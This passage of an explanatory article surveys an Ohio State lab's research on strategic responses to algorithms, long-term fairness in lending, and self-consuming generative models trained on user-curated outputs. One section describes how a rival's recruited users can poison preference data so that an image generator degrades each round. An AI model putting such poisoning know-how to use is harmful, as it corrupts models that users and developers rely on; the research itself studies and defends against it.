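Most of these models assume that people know the decision rule and work out the best response to it. Many applicants may now ask a chatbot for advice instead. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) compared the theoretical best response with advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance. They gave the language models each person's features but not the scoring formula, and had them divide that person's effort among the features that could change.

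In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the theoretical response. Almost all the effort in the theoretical response went into computer skills, while GPT-5 also recommended more education. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for people who follow a chatbot's advice. Loans are an exception, because the theoretical response raised scores by 0.095 and the language models' advice raised them by 0.01 at most. The evidence on fairness is also limited, since at least one of the three language models came within 0.03 of the theory's gap between groups in each of 15 comparisons, but the others could be further away. The study had no human participants, so it does not provide the data on real behaviour that Zhang called for in her research statement.

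### Objections and replies

The lack of such data is a problem for the whole field. Gohar and colleagues list the complexity of real situations, limited access to demographic data and the gap between theoretical guarantees and empirical evaluation among its open challenges. Two of these critics, Yang Liu and Kun Zhang, also co-wrote the 2020 paper on qualification.

That paper acknowledges its main weaknesses. Its conclusions depend on how likely people are to become or stay qualified after each decision. Those probabilities are extremely hard to measure, and small changes in them can reverse a result. The theory covers cases with one equilibrium, while real populations may have several or none. The experiments start from real data, but the researchers simulated everything after that. The models are therefore poor at predicting what a particular constraint will do to a particular group. But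 they provide a consistent counterexample, which is enough to refute the general claim that equalising decisions now must reduce inequality later.

A different objection is that the decision-maker in these models is short-sighted. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) studied a lender that plans ahead. They define fairness as a small difference between the groups' average scores after the lender's decisions, and the price of fairness as the largest share of its maximum profit that the lender could lose by meeting this requirement. In a single round, the price can approach 100% as the permitted difference shrinks, even if the groups start out almost identical.

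Over many rounds, the lender can do much better by investing in people whose scores it expects to rise, even if it loses money on some of them at first. Scores have a maximum, so both groups eventually gather near the top, where lending is profitable and the gap between them is small. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

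Jabbari and Wang thus show that short-term thinking can be part of the reason fairness conflicts with profit. But their guarantees have demanding conditions. One requires that defaults be very rare among the people the lender invests in and that people with the top score never default. The lender must also be able to bear the early losses. It never lends to people whose loans would be expected to both lose money and lower their scores, so a group with many such people can remain behind.

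## What does her Ohio State group study now?

Zhang leads the ETHIC Lab, short for Ethical and Trustworthy Human-Intelligent Computing. In her fairness research, she studied how a lender's decisions change the applicants it sees next. Recently, the group has mainly studied a similar feedback loop in generative models, where users choose among a model's outputs and their choices become training data for the next model.

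### The students

The lab's page names nine PhD students, including her most frequent recent co-authors:

| PhD student | Joined | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Tian Xie | Autumn 2022 | Long-term fairness, robustness, safety tests for language models |
| Xuwei Tan | Autumn 2022 | Models that combine images and text, trustworthy AI, AI for science |
| Zhiqun Zuo | Autumn 2022 | Definitions of fairness, alignment of language models |
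| Zhongteng Cai | Autumn 2023 | Privacy, fairness and reliability in generative models |
| Elnaz Nowrouzi | Autumn 2023 | Robustness, alignment, human-centred design |
| Ding Zhu | Spring 2024 | Learning from unbalanced data and noisy feedback |
| Xiukun Wei | Autumn 2024 | Game theory, AI safety, markets for generative AI |
| Yang Zhang | Autumn 2025 | Theory of alignment, interacting agents |
| Shihao Wang | Autumn 2025 | Privacy, attacks on machine learning, language-model safety |

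The page doesn't show whether any of them has a second adviser. It also lists two master's students and two undergraduates, one of whom, Pavan Rauch, co-wrote the study of chatbot advice with Xie and Zhang. The five former members were master's students or undergraduates, and the page doesn't list where they went. It lists no PhD graduates, but the first of the nine students only arrived in 2022.

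Some regular co-authors are not on the page. T. Pham, for example, is first author of five papers in *Publications*, the list on Zhang's website, all with Ping Zhang as last author. Those papers belong to the group's applied work and its work on changed data. In *Profile*, Xueru Zhang lists healthcare and earth sciences among her research topics. The health papers are about predicting clinical risks such as heart complications in cancer survivors, and Tan is first author of the paper on the drought dataset, DroughtSet. One of the papers on domain generalization is about whether a model stays fair as well as accurate on data from a new source.

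### Training on chosen outputs

Developers now train many generative models partly on text and images that earlier models produced. This self-consuming training is cheap and hard to avoid as synthetic material spreads across the web, but it can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and quality.

In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of collapse inside image generators. They passed each generation's images through the original model and found that its internal representations of different kinds of image became harder to tell apart. To counter this, they train a classifier on the representations of real images and discard any synthetic image it cannot confidently classify. They report that this works better than existing methods, without extra training compute or human labels.

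Some image services curate their training data by showing users several versions of a picture and training the next model only on the versions they pick. In 2024 Damien Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model trained this way ends up producing the outputs with the highest reward, a measure of how much users like them. Their proof assumes that users choose honestly, that the model learns only from its own outputs, and that preferences never change. Zhang's group has since dropped each assumption in turn.

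### When some users choose dishonestly

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that recruits people to make misleading choices on a rival's platform. Let m be the share of malicious users, r the reward that honest users assign to an output, and s the reward that the malicious users act on. If users choose among very many outputs, the update rule implies that the average of exp(r) changes in one round by

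(1 − m) × Var(exp(r)) / E(exp(r)) + m × Cov(exp(r), exp(s)) / E(exp(s))

The first term comes from honest choices and is never negative. The second depends on whether malicious users tend to pick what honest users like. If they click at random, the covariance is zero, so progress slows but does not reverse. If they systematically prefer what honest users dislike, the covariance is negative, and the model can get worse every round.

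Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They gave the classes rewards from 10 for aeroplanes down to 1 for trucks. In each round, the model produced 50,000 images and trained on 25,000 of them. With honest preferences, the model produced more and more aeroplanes. When the researchers reversed a carefully selected 20% of the preferences, it produced mostly the three least popular classes. Reversing 20% at random did less harm, although the results varied a lot between runs.

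After just one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest choices and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. A perfectly balanced set of images would average 5.5, so the attacks removed nearly all the benefit of curation.

Adding real data brought the model closer to the real mix of images, but not to what users wanted, because the data contained no information about users' preferences. Filtering out unusual choices might help, but Wei and Zhang warn that it could also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. Their experiments assume the attacker knows how many of the altered choices will reach the training data, which a real attacker might not know.

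### When models train on each other

A model's training data may also include another model's outputs, chosen by people with different preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Yang Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mix of real data, unselected synthetic data and curated synthetic data, some of it from the other model.

They proved that the pair settles at a single stable point if both models use enough real data. They then asked how a little more curation for one model changes its average reward J at that point. If λ is the curated share of its training data, the answer is

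dJ/dλ = (g · S a) / (1 − λ)

Here a is the direction in which curated data push the model's parameters, g is the direction that raises its reward fastest, and the matrix S describes how the loop between the models transforms a push. Even if a and g point in similar directions, S can reverse the push.

For example, suppose users want colourful captions, and extra curation makes captions one unit more colourful but one unit shorter. An image model learns from the captions, and its pictures become two units less colourful for every unit of length lost. The caption model then learns from those pictures. Its captions gain one unit of colour directly and lose two through the image model, so curating for colour makes them less colourful.

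Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of the same reversal, but if its two models update in turn, they never reach the stable point, because part of any deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.64 each time. A simulation with 24-dimensional models is better evidence. More curation for the first model raised both models' rewards when the link between them was weak. When the link was strong, it still raised the first model's reward but lowered the second's, even though it initially pushed the second in a helpful direction.

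The researchers also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. Raising the curated share of the warm model's data from 50% to 60% increased that model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but reduced it in a setting where that share was larger. The extra curated data included more images that the cool model's users had chosen for their cool colours, which is a simpler explanation for the reversal than the matrix S.

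In a third test, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's reward on its own task hardly changed, but it improved on the kind of text the other normally handled. Testing the models only on their original tasks would have missed most of this effect.

The convergence proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which is a stricter condition than the one in Zhang's privacy proofs. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, so the image and language experiments test whether similar behaviour occurs without it.

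Three more papers from 2026 extend this line of research. The first, with Yaxuan Wang and Yang Liu of Santa Cruz, examines bias in language models that retrain on synthetic data while user feedback also shapes what they learn. Zhang and colleagues report that preference bias grows systematically. The second, *Market Games for Generative Models*, covers how model providers compete and when a new one should enter the market. The third studies the stability and diversity of networks of self-consuming models.

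### When preferences change with the model

People's tastes may also shift toward what a model shows them. In October 2026 Wei and colleagues added this to the loop. In their model, a user who sees K outputs picks output x with probability

exp(τ r(x)) / (the sum of exp(τ r) over all K outputs)

The number τ sets how consistently users pick what they prefer. The reward r(x) measures how closely the features of x match the users' current preferences. After each round, the preferences move a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

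The model's distribution of outputs, p, changes according to

p′ = (1 − η) · p_ref + η · p · H

where η is the synthetic share of the training data and p_ref is the distribution of the reference data, a fixed set that the company mixes in every round. H is an output's share among the chosen outputs divided by its share among all outputs. It is above 1 for outputs that users choose more often than average.

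Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A and B, and users with fixed preferences choose one output from each pair. If τ is 1 and A's reward is one unit higher than B's, users pick A from 73% of the pairs that contain both. If A makes up 60% of outputs, 36% of pairs contain only A and 48% contain both, so A's share of the chosen outputs is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.73, or 71%. With only synthetic data and no reference data, the next model also produces A 71% of the time. A's share rises to 81% a round later, and B eventually disappears.

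If half the training data are reference data, split evenly between A and B, then A's next share is 25% plus half of its share among the chosen outputs. A's share settles near 61%, whether it starts at 10% or 90%.

Wei and colleagues proved that when users' preferences change and the model trains only on synthetic data, any single output can become the only one the model produces. Users' preferences then match that output. This is certain to happen if an output has a large enough initial lead and no other output has identical features. With enough reference data, the model and its users instead converge to the same equilibrium from every starting point.

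In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, τ was 5. When users initially preferred aeroplanes and all training data were synthetic, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% over 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% reference data, all ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases. In three runs with a second type of image generator, aeroplanes made up 58% to 59% of the images after ten rounds. On AG News, when users initially preferred sports, GPT-2, an early language model, was producing more than 90% sports stories after ten rounds.

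### How far the theory reaches

The proof of a single equilibrium requires η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where

L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w is about 109, so the condition requires a synthetic share below 0.28%. If preferences are fixed, only L_p matters and the limit is 0.72%. The two-output example was stable with a 50% synthetic share, so the condition is far stricter than necessary there. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case and that larger shares can work in practice.

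At τ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, the limit is less than one synthetic example in ten billion. The smallest synthetic share reported for CIFAR-10 or AG News is 10%, about a billion times the limit, apart from an AG News run with no synthetic data. The experiments therefore show stability well outside the guaranteed range but don't test the guarantee itself.

The lock-in theorem has a similar gap. With the features from these experiments, it guarantees a takeover only by a class that already makes up more than 87.5% of outputs, and aeroplanes started at about 10%.

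The update rule also predicts much faster change than the researchers saw, so the experiments support its predicted direction better than its predicted speed. At τ = 5, with only synthetic data and a very large choice of candidates, the share of aeroplanes should rise from 10% to about 94% in one round. At τ = 1 it should pass 95% within six rounds, but the classes were still close to balanced in the experiment. A likely reason is that each round's brief retraining moves the model only part of the way toward its new training data.

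Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) found much looser conditions for fixed preferences in a separate analysis, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. They allowed users to differ from one another and to choose inconsistently, and proved that the loop converges to a single equilibrium if the share of reference data is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates users choose from. With two candidates, the proof requires more than half the data to be reference data, however strong the preferences are. The synthetic share can therefore be nearly half, about 70 times the 0.72% limit. With ten candidates, the proof requires more than 90% reference data, and whether the loop converges with less is an open question.

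Zhao and colleagues showed that if the number of candidates is unlimited, any amount of reference data is enough under mild conditions, including that the most popular outputs have some chance of appearing at the start. This case is closer to the CIFAR-10 experiments, which used the unlimited-choice version of the rule. Preferences in those experiments moved only 1% of the way toward the model's outputs each round, so they were almost fixed for 20 rounds, which makes the experiments a weak test of the effect of changing preferences.

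Letting preferences follow the model can change the outcome a great deal. Suppose there are two outputs with unrelated features, evenly split reference data and an unlimited number of candidates. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, there is then a single, balanced equilibrium only while the synthetic share is below 1/(1 + τ/2). At τ = 1 the cut-off is two thirds, so with 80% synthetic data one output ends up with a share of about 81%, and the starting point determines which one. With fixed preferences, only one result would be possible.

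At τ = 5 the cut-off falls to about 29%. With ten classes and half synthetic data, one of the mixes in the experiments, the same rules allow a balanced equilibrium and ten others, each with one class making up about half of the outputs. Some minimum amount of reference data is therefore necessary when preferences change, though the proven condition requires far more than these examples need.

### Choosing what to mix in

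Wei and colleagues also designed a method for finding the cheapest reference data that keep chosen kinds of output above a minimum share. They tested it on CIFAR-10, requiring frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the output, and assigned these classes high collection costs. The mix they found with this method contained 67% synthetic data, cost 44,043 units per round and kept all four classes above 8% after 20 rounds. Evenly split reference data also met the target with 20% synthetic data, but cost 65,600 units per round. With 50% synthetic data, the even split cost 41,000 units and missed the target for all four classes.

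The drawback of this saving is that classes nobody asked to protect can disappear. The designed reference data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs. Under the update rule, a class that is missing from the reference data and not favoured by users loses at least a third of its share every round, so it soon disappears. A company would therefore have to list every class it wants to keep.

The method worked less well for text. GPT-2 did not accurately reproduce the mix of topics in its training data, so the researchers raised the target in their calculation to compensate. World news still reached 14% rather than the 15% they wanted, and the designed mix cost more than either evenly split mix they compared it with.
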